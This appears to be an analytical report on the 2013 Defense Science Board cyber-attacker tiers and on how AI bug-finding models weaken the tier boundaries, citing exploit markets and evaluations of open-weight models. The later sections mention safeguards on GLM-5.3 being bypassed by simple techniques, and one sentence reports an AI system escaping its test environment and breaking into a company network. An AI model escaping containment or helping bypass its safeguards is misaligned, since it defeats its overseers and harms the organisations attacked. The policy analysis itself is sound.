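*Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a survey that the research organisation MITRE produced for the Department of Homeland Security, describes the six tiers as "frequently cited", and not only in military work. Works that cite the 2013 report may adopt the tiers, change them, or draw on something else in it. The MITRE survey describes the tiers accurately but develops a different model for its own use. A federal guide to resilient systems lists the report among its references, and the Board's own 2017 report on deterrence cites it for the meaning of "cyber".

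Several newer schemes also rank or group attackers, but this similarity alone does not show that they are based on the hierarchy, and some are more likely based on another source.

### How MITRE rated the hierarchy

The Department of Homeland Security wanted banks to adopt new security technology faster and needed a way to describe the attacks that technology was supposed to stop, so Bodeau and colleagues compared 23 frameworks and models. Their summary of the hierarchy (p. 15) keeps the division into attackers who exploit known vulnerabilities, discover new ones or create them. It also distinguishes the tiers by expertise, resources, scale, timeframe, the use of proxies, and links to criminals, terrorists or states. So many criteria on a single scale support the complaint that the tiers measure several things at once.

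The survey describes the hierarchy as suited to "risk framing", the early stage when an organisation writes down its assumptions about who might attack it. It rates the hierarchy's level of detail, complexity and rigour as low, and defines a low-rigour model as "vague and incomplete" and meant mainly for explaining things. These low ratings matter less because the task force wanted a common language, not a formula. But the hierarchy has no rules for calculating anything, and experts have to supply the data, so two analysts could easily put the same attacker in different tiers.

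The survey also sets out criteria for models used in risk framing, which is the use it assigns to the hierarchy. Eleven of these criteria apply, and the hierarchy meets five, including those for definitions and for the range of attackers covered. It falls short on the other six, which include describing the consequences of an attack, giving enough examples and helping people write attack scenarios.

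MITRE's own method, Cyber Prep, meets eight of the eleven when rated together with the framework it builds on. Cyber Prep records an attacker's goals, persistence, concern for stealth and other traits separately. Bodeau co-wrote Cyber Prep, so the comparison was not impartial. The survey rates Cyber Prep low for adoption and the hierarchy medium. People seem to have preferred the cruder scheme, perhaps because six numbered tiers are easier to remember than a page of attributes.

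I would not lean heavily on any single rating, though.

The survey rates the hierarchy as highly compatible with the government's standard guide to risk assessment in one table, but gives it the lowest mark for compatibility with standards in another. The tables are also inconsistent about whether the hierarchy's scope is broad or narrow.

The survey's clearest praise for the hierarchy, on page 37, is that it and the framework behind Cyber Prep are the only models reviewed that were intended for use beyond a single organisation. The task force was writing about an entire department and the country it defends, so its tiers can describe a threat to a whole industry.

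The survey's index of concepts, on pages 53 to 56, lists the hierarchy as a source for the ideas of a threat actor, technical sophistication, scale and timeframe. The index has no entry for the hierarchy's most distinctive feature, the kind of vulnerability an attacker can use, although the survey describes it correctly on page 15. The survey concludes that no existing model met the programme's needs and develops one with separate parts for an attacker's intent, targeting and capabilities.

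### Citing the report without using the tiers

*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers almost the same subject as the 2013 report and lists it among its references (p. 53). The listing alone doesn't show that Ross and colleagues borrowed the tiers, and their procedure for analysing a system describes attackers differently.

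An analyst following the procedure first identifies the resources a mission depends on, then writes attack scenarios. Each scenario describes the stages of an attack, with the attacker's goal and the parts of the system compromised at each stage. The guide treats any specific malicious program only as an example, because engineers should assume that attackers will use code nobody foresaw. This assumption doesn't correspond to a tier, since unforeseen code may exploit an old flaw or a new one.

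Ross and colleagues still address the concerns behind the higher tiers. They suggest studying how easily an attack through a zero-day could spread among similar components, and writing scenarios in which the attacker targets the organisations that build or maintain the system. They also suggest scoring a defence by its effect on the attacker's return on investment, much as the task force hoped to raise attackers' costs. An engineer who wants to stop an intruder from spreading can do much of this work without knowing whether the original flaw was accidental.

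The MITRE and NIST citations are not independent evidence of the report's influence. Bodeau is an author of both documents, and two of her MITRE colleagues also worked on the NIST guide. MITRE also had a representative on the 2013 task force.

Pentagon guidance on cyber testing organises attacks by phase, according to Bodeau and colleagues. The 2013 guidelines used seven phases, while the 2018 guidebook has four (prepare, gain access, propagate and affect), with reconnaissance and remote control of the attack running through all of them. Phases and tiers are compatible, because a Tier II team and a Tier IV team can both go through all four phases. But a test director can't work out from the phases alone whether the red team should spend a month looking for new flaws or use only published ones.

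Military analysts can also choose from many civilian threat models. In *Toward Better Use of Cyber Threat Models in Defence Environments*, Johnson and Karafili describe widespread use of these models in the defence sector, but argue that they often lack the breadth needed to analyse military capabilities. The hierarchy, by contrast, is broad but lacks detail.

Some authors working on military systems did not cite the report at all. Hamilton and Gray (2018), in *Mission- and life-critical cyber resilience for military platforms*, complained that there was "not yet a standard hierarchy" for levels of cyber resilience. They proposed three tiers of their own, but these rank defences:

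- Silver means checking each program embedded in a vehicle or aircraft for flaws.
- Gold adds monitoring that notices odd behaviour and contains the damage, even if the attack is new.
- Platinum means redesigning hardware and software together so that engineers can prove whole categories of flaw impossible.

The authors worked for BAE Systems, which develops such products. Their scheme could complement the six tiers, because a buyer needs to know both how good a defence is and whom it is meant to stop. But a higher level of defence doesn't necessarily match a higher tier of attacker. Someone searching for buffer overflows would find none in a design proven free of them, but an attacker who replaced the chip could make that proof irrelevant.

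### The Board's own later grouping

The Board's 2017 report on deterrence does not keep using the tiers, even though James Gosler co-chaired both the group that wrote it and the 2013 task force. It cites the 2013 report in a footnote on page 2 to explain that "cyber" covers the computers inside weapons as well as ordinary office networks.

On page 4 the group sorted threats by who posed them. Major powers such as Russia and China could threaten essential services and increasingly interfere with an American military response. Lesser powers such as Iran and North Korea, and possibly some non-state groups, might become able to launch a catastrophic attack. A wider range of states and other actors could do serious cumulative harm through many small attacks.

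This grouping has no tier numbers but keeps some of the reasoning behind them. The group thought better defences could deny Iran and North Korea the ability to cause a catastrophe, while the United States would have to rely heavily on deterring Russia and China, partly because the major powers could "influence supply chains and exploit vulnerabilities at scale" (p. 12). That description is close to a definition of Tiers V and VI, but the group applied it to countries it had already named.

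The Board's other 2017 cyber study, on the supply chain, describes in more detail how an attacker creates a vulnerability. Bodeau and colleagues summarise its model as four phases: intelligence and planning, design and creation, insertion, and achieving the effect. These phases are more practical for a defender than a tier number, because each one is a chance to catch the attacker. A company might notice someone collecting information about its suppliers long before an altered part arrives.

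### Similar schemes in aerospace

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have published threat models for aircraft and satellites. In *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems*, Habler, Bitton and Shabtai (2022) define a threat actor as an individual, group or state responsible for an incident that could affect an aircraft's security or safety. They say they based their scheme on NIST's.

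A later framework that classifies threat actors from lone individuals to governments did not necessarily take the idea from the Defense Science Board. NIST's risk-assessment guide of September 2012, published four months before the board's report, had already defined threat actors as "individuals, groups, organizations, or states". Even having exactly six levels would be weak evidence of borrowing, since anyone dividing such a range into steps might arrive at six.

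Habler and colleagues also separate the actor from its capabilities, which they divide into access, position, knowledge and materials. These distinctions make sense for an aircraft because a passenger connected to the cabin network and a person on the ground with a radio transmitter have different opportunities, even if they are equally skilled. Habler and colleagues treat a vulnerability as a characteristic of the aircraft's equipment or technology, whereas the task force defined attackers by the kind of vulnerability involved.

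Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues (2023) published the satellite paper in *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* and have since extended it to cover more than 200 publicly reported incidents between 1962 and 2026. They assign incidents to an "adversary capability tier" where the evidence allows, record the suspected attacker separately, and mark what is reported, inferred or unknown. The task force could have avoided much of the trouble over agent.btz by doing the same.

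The word "tier" is weak evidence of a connection to the 2013 report. Peled and colleagues say they based their work on other sources, mainly ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker techniques, and SPARTA, a similar catalogue for spacecraft.

Satellite researchers also have a good reason not to sort attackers by whether they use known, new or created flaws. Many of the incidents involve jamming, in which an attacker drowns out a satellite signal with a stronger one. Radio receivers' vulnerability to jamming is well known, so a jammer would belong in the low tiers. Those tiers assume that a known flaw is easy to fix, but no software patch removes this one, and jamming a large region may take a state's equipment.

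A Canadian military framework from 2016 may draw on yet another source, the Sandia matrix of 2007. According to Bodeau and colleagues, the framework describes an adversary by type, motivation, commitment and resources. The last two are also the matrix's two families of attributes. This could be a coincidence, but the framework resembles the matrix more closely than it does the six tiers.

### Similar schemes in AI security

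*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, deals with the theft of advanced AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them has most of what is needed to run the model. The report defines five levels of "operational capacity". The lowest is roughly what one capable person could do in several days with up to $1,000. The highest is roughly what about 1,000 people could do over years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

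RAND's levels describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can run a cheap operation against one company and a very expensive one against another. This is consistent with the task force's warning that capable attackers use the simplest method that will work. The dollar figures in the two reports are not directly comparable, because the task force estimated the cost of entering a tier, while RAND's figures are budgets for a single operation.

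RAND listed methods of attack, such as exploiting new flaws and tampering with suppliers, separately from its attacker levels and estimated which levels could carry out each one. This makes its framework easier to update than the six tiers. If new flaws become easier to find, an analyst can change one estimate and leave RAND's levels alone, but under the Defense Science Board's hierarchy many more attackers would qualify for Tier III.

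A more recent scheme covers people who might misuse an AI model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon without specifying whom it would help. A model that adds little to a state laboratory's abilities might still greatly help an amateur. The omission matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall.

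Zhang's scheme has six attributes rather than six levels: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has its own tiers, which Zhang drew from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Zhang wants the scheme to serve as a "common language". The task force used the same phrase to justify its hierarchy, but the phrase is too ordinary to suggest borrowing. The attributes don't include the kind of vulnerability an attacker can use, which is reasonable because the scheme also has to cover biological weapons.

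### What a list of actors leaves out

The table compares the hierarchy with the schemes closest to it in wording or purpose. Only the MITRE summary clearly derives its categories from the 2013 tiers.

| Scheme | What it sorts | What happens to known, new and created flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Task force, 2013 | Attackers, mainly by capability | They define the three pairs of tiers |
| Bodeau and colleagues' summary | The same six tiers | The distinction survives |
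| Defense Science Board, deterrence report | Major powers, lesser powers and others | It no longer defines the groups |
| RAND, 2024 | Operations, by people, time and money | New flaws and supplier attacks become methods on a separate list |

The biggest loss in moving from tiers to a list of actors is the connection between the attacker and the remedy. A hospital told to prepare for organised crime can guess the attackers' motive but not whether prompt patching would be enough, because one gang may rent an old attack kit while another pays for a flaw that nobody has reported. A hospital warned about Tier II attackers would at least know that the flaws they exploit are publicly known and that it can probably fix them.

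An actor's abilities can also change while its label stays the same, as when a lesser power buys a new exploit. The Defense Science Board's deterrence group recognised this when it wrote that lesser powers might use tools that were "indigenous, purchased, or transferred".

Lists of attacker types can also omit an important one. Bodeau and colleagues point out that a 2016 handbook from American bank regulators divided attackers into internal and external ones without considering threats from states. A bank that relied on it might have given little thought to governments that rob financial institutions, as North Korea does. A capability scale avoids this gap because it covers anyone who can do what a tier describes.

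The table of tiers in the 2013 report includes criminals and states, which later authors could use as the start of a list of actors.

Actor types are useful for judging how likely an attack is. The hierarchy's tiers describe what attackers are able to do, such as planting a flaw in a bank's software, but not whether they are likely to do it. In the Bank of England's CBEST method, analysts study particular attackers' identities, motives and habits, then design realistic tests around them. Deterrence also depends on identity, because a government has to direct its threats at particular actors.

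A framework can record both an attacker's motive and the kind of vulnerability the attacker exploits. Intel's Threat Agent Library, first published in 2007, describes 22 types of attacker by eight attributes, such as skills, resources and objectives. Adding the kind of vulnerability as a ninth would let a defender record that two criminal groups with the same motive need different defences.

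## Is finding an unknown vulnerability still beyond low-tier attackers?

Finding an unknown vulnerability is probably no longer beyond low-tier attackers, at least for ordinary software. The hierarchy separates Tier II from Tier III on the assumption that discovering a new flaw takes skill and money that low-tier attackers don't have. On page 2, the Defense Science Board task force described Tier III and IV attackers as "better funded" and expert enough to find new vulnerabilities. But an attacker without that funding or expertise can use or buy someone else's discovery, or have a computer search for flaws.

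The hierarchy accounts fairly well for attackers who borrow other people's tools. It accounts less well for the market in undisclosed flaws, which lets organisations with no researchers use flaws they could never have found. AI is the biggest problem for the boundary between attackers who can find unknown vulnerabilities and those who can't, because anyone can now download a model that builds working exploits by itself.

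### Leaked exploits

The best-known borrowed exploit is EternalBlue, which attacked a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The NSA developed it and, according to the *Washington Post*, used it for more than five years. After learning of its theft, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On 12 May, it was used in WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded $300 to unlock them. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

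EternalBlue came from one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies, but WannaCry was still a low-tier attack by the definition on page 2, because it exploited a known vulnerability. A patch that blocked the exploit had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. The task force had foreseen this kind of borrowing, writing on page 22 that low-tier actors could use "very sophisticated tools and techniques developed and exposed by others". A leak that exposes such tools to amateurs usually also alerts the maker of the vulnerable software.

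Low-tier attackers can sometimes exploit a flaw before the vendor patches it. In July 2015 intruders published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, including an exploit for a Flash flaw that Adobe didn't know about. Criminals added it to several attack kits within about two days, and Adobe released a patch a day later, so anyone who rented one of those kits in between had a zero-day exploit.

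Attackers have also become quick to exploit flaws after the maker announces them. Arghire (2026), in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, describes a critical flaw in GitLab, a program that companies use to store and manage their code. It let outsiders read files on the server without logging in. A company that installs patches once a month is nearly as exposed to such an attack as to a zero-day, although the attacker is still in Tier II.

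### The zero-day market

Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days that attackers used before a patch was available. The latest, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), reports 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. Google linked 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. The table, which includes probable attributions, combines these reports with the figure for state groups in Decipher's *Google* (2026).

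| Attacker | Zero-days used in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors and their customers | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 15 |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 |
| Unknown | 48 |

This was the first year in which more zero-days were attributed to spyware vendors than to state spies. Vendors also lead by 15 to 12 if we count only firm attributions, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. That lead is small compared with the 48 unattributed cases, and the count covers only detected and disclosed attacks, so the order could easily be wrong. The table is better evidence that buying is common than that vendors are ahead of states.

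The vendors' customers are mostly governments. In 2016 the *New York Times* reported that NSO Group, an Israeli vendor, charged a $500,000 installation fee and another $650,000 to spy on ten phones. At that price, a police force with no researchers of its own can break into a phone through a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about.

It's hard to say which tier that police force is in. It has discovered no vulnerabilities itself, so it fails the page 2 test for Tier III, but patching can't stop it, and that is the reason for separating Tier III from Tier II. The task force came close to this problem only in its remark about states lending capabilities to proxies. The definition of Tier III would work better if it covered attackers who *use* unknown vulnerabilities, wherever they got them.

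Many attackers can also use the same exploit. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* describes a set of iPhone exploits that Google found in separate campaigns by several spyware vendors and suspected state groups, with targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Most of these attackers presumably did not find the flaws themselves.

Prices still keep amateurs out of the top of the market. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. Exploits for less well-protected software are much cheaper. In the summer of 2025 a seller on a criminal forum advertised one for WinRAR, a popular file-compression program, for $80,000. That July, a Russian-linked crime group used a WinRAR zero-day to break into its victims' systems, according to Charrier and colleagues, who had never seen the group get in that way before. Another Russian group was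 using the same flaw at about the same time. We would expect this after a sale, but it doesn't prove there was one.

A gang that extorts millions of dollars can afford $80,000, but such a gang was never in the low tiers. Google attributed all 42 zero-days whose users it could identify to governments, their suppliers or professional criminals. As of 2025, the visible evidence still roughly supported the idea that low-tier attackers didn't use unknown flaws.

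### Machines that look for flaws

By August 2025, AI systems could find software flaws cheaply. That month DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs totalling about 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

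Not every task produced a finding, and that figure covers running the systems but not the two years the teams spent building them. But DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open source, so later users don't have to pay for that work again.

Google's system, Big Sleep, reported its first batch of 20 flaws in open-source software the same month. The AI found and reproduced each flaw, and a human expert checked the report before Google sent it to the software's maintainers. A few weeks earlier, Google had announced that Big Sleep had found a SQLite flaw that previously only attackers had known about. SQLite is a database program built into most phones. Google did not publish a cost per finding.

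Progress was much faster in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, call Mythos Preview the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic initially gave the model only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Symantec had counted fewer than 5,000 new vulnerabilities in all of 2011.

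Restricting access delayed the spread of this capability by only a few months. In August the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. Zhipu reported that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in reporting weaknesses, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Safeguards matter less on an open-weight model than on a closed one anyway, because people who have the weights can remove them.

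### How long do the strongest models stay private?

The time open-weight models take to match a capability of closed models is a rough measure of how long low-tier attackers have to wait for it. Lee and Barry (2026) put this delay at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, using an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some models' scores rest on only a few tests.

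Other evaluators have reached similar answers with different tests:

- The UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated four to seven months in July 2026. Through most of 2025 it had measured six to ten.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that a model released in June was about as good at cyber tasks as one Anthropic had released in February.
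- Lyptus Research measured a gap of 5.7 months on 291 tasks, The Decoder reported. It also found that the length of task AI could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the free models were about one doubling behind.

A newer result is consistent with these. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model whose weights came out in November matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest simulated network.

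Half a year is much more useful to a software company that can find and fix its flaws in that time than to a hospital whose scanners get an update every few years.

### A thousand dollars

Most of these tests don't measure discovery alone, and some don't measure it at all. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment of another open-weight model, one benchmark gives the model a vulnerability and tests whether it can build an exploit. That is closer to writing tools for known flaws, the skill that separates Tier II from Tier I, so a model that does it well removes most of the difference between the two tiers.

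The most telling experiment for the hierarchy used flaws that fall between known and unknown. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's source code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and had it work backwards to the flaws. It produced working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. If a victim merely opened a web page, the attacker could have read files on the computer and stolen saved passwords.

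A flaw like this is public in the sense that anyone who reads the code closely enough can work out what it is, so the attacker is in Tier II by the definition on page 22. But the user has no patch to install, so the remedy for Tier II doesn't work. $1,000 is also less than the price of the most expensive attack kits in the 2013 report.

The price excludes the time and expertise the researchers needed to choose the target and set up the experiment. A beginner would probably have wasted some money first. None of these evaluations directly tested whether low-tier attackers can now find unknown vulnerabilities, which would require giving a novice a model and a budget and observing the result.

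Sorting real flaws from false alarms has also required skill. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the paper introducing CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, reports that AI agents produced 759 crashes, from which people confirmed nine zero-days by hand. That is about 84 crashes for every confirmed flaw, and an amateur may not be able to tell which crashes point to real flaws. But this skill matters less once a model can build the whole exploit, because an attacker doesn't need to understand a crash if the model can keep trying until one of its exploits works.

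### Are attackers doing this?

Nearly all the finds described so far came from defenders, researchers or AI companies, partly because criminals don't announce the flaws they find. Google's count might eventually show a change, but the latest one stops at the end of 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview or GLM-5.3 existed, so we can't learn much about the effect of either model from its steady totals.

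Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argued in September that opportunistic attackers don't need zero-days, because flaws that are years old still get them into plenty of systems and they won't do extra work unless they have to. Sanabria had seen no rise in the use of zero-days and little sign that criminals were routinely creating them with AI, though he expected them to adopt it quickly if it could do the entire job. This is a good explanation of why the boundary might look intact for a while. It also raises a slight problem for the Pentagon's low-tier programme, because better patching would remove the easy targets and give criminals a reason to start looking for new flaws.

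A few weeks later, *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) described a break-in at DIVD, a Dutch volunteer group that finds and reports vulnerabilities. An AI agent used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in the group's help-desk software to gain full control of a server within seconds, then stole data and moved on to other services. The case shows that an AI agent has used unknown flaws in a real attack, but not that the attacker was low-tier or that the agent found the flaws itself.

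Lambert (2026) recounts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that late October brought so many announcements of critical flaws that people called it "Black October". Emergency responders were stretched thin. But announcements of flaws are not attacks, and Lambert thought the strain might be a sign that the system was working.

### Can defenders use the same tools?

Defenders can also use AI models to find vulnerabilities, and they have some advantages. A software company can run the best available model on its own code before release, with the full source and its own engineers to help. No attacker can then use the flaws it fixes. If attackers are limited to open-weight models, they will be searching code that a stronger model has already checked.

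An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Suppose a program has 200 flaws that an open-weight model could find, and its maker finds and fixes 95 percent of them, leaving ten. The attacker's search becomes about twenty times less productive, but at $1,000 per exploit that may not be enough. Much software also has no company behind it with time to run a search.

When defenders find and fix 10,000 unknown vulnerabilities, those vulnerabilities become known, and attackers can learn from each fix where to look. This helps people who patch promptly but puts everyone else at greater risk. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had this in mind when they warned organisations in June 2026 to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with them that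 it was too late to keep these capabilities away from malicious users.

### Is a flaw enough?

Finding a flaw is only a small part of a spying operation that may have to stay hidden for months. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the resources states have for this work, including large teams and computer networks that can't easily be traced to them. Thrill-seekers mostly have public tools and little sophistication. A downloaded model narrows the gap in technical skill but doesn't give them a hard-to-trace network or the patience for a long operation.

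Organisation and scale, the marks of Tier IV, are therefore the part of the middle-tier definition that AI has weakened least. Test results support this. In trials by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

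But teamwork may not stay out of reach. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, points out that most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any single task, such as finding flaws. Saxe expects AI to make a larger difference by helping with many tasks at once, so that one person can direct a group of agents through all the stages of a break-in. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that this has already begun. Its main example is the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which an AI system found new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into the company's network. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the government and its tone is urgent, but the incident was real. However, it involved a leading laboratory's models and computers, which a low-tier attacker doesn't have yet.

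If the six-month gap holds, "yet" may not be a long time.

### What is left of the middle tiers

The distinction between known and unknown flaws still holds because it depends on the remedy, not the attacker. The Firefox experiment suggests basing it on whether the defender has a patch available rather than whether the flaw is public.

The claim that finding an unknown vulnerability takes unusual skill and money still holds only for difficult targets. Buyers would not pay $7 million for an iPhone exploit if beginners could easily produce one. By the end of 2026, the claim was weak for ordinary help-desk programs and old open-source libraries. The difficulty of the target therefore matters as much here as it does for planted flaws.

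The definitions on page 22 also put an attacker who relies on an AI model in two different tiers. A teenager who asks a downloaded model to find a flaw in a school's website and break in would be Tier I for relying on something else to write the malicious code, but Tier III because the attack uses a previously unknown flaw. RAND's separate list of methods avoids this contradiction.

This matters most for the task force's minimum requirement, that every system must defend against Tiers I and II. If the teenager counts as a low-tier attacker, that requirement becomes as untestable as protection from Tiers III and IV. A buyer could avoid this by requiring protection against all publicly known vulnerabilities and leaving attackers out of the contract. The buyer would then need a separate test of how well the system copes with a break-in, even if only amateurs are likely to attack it.
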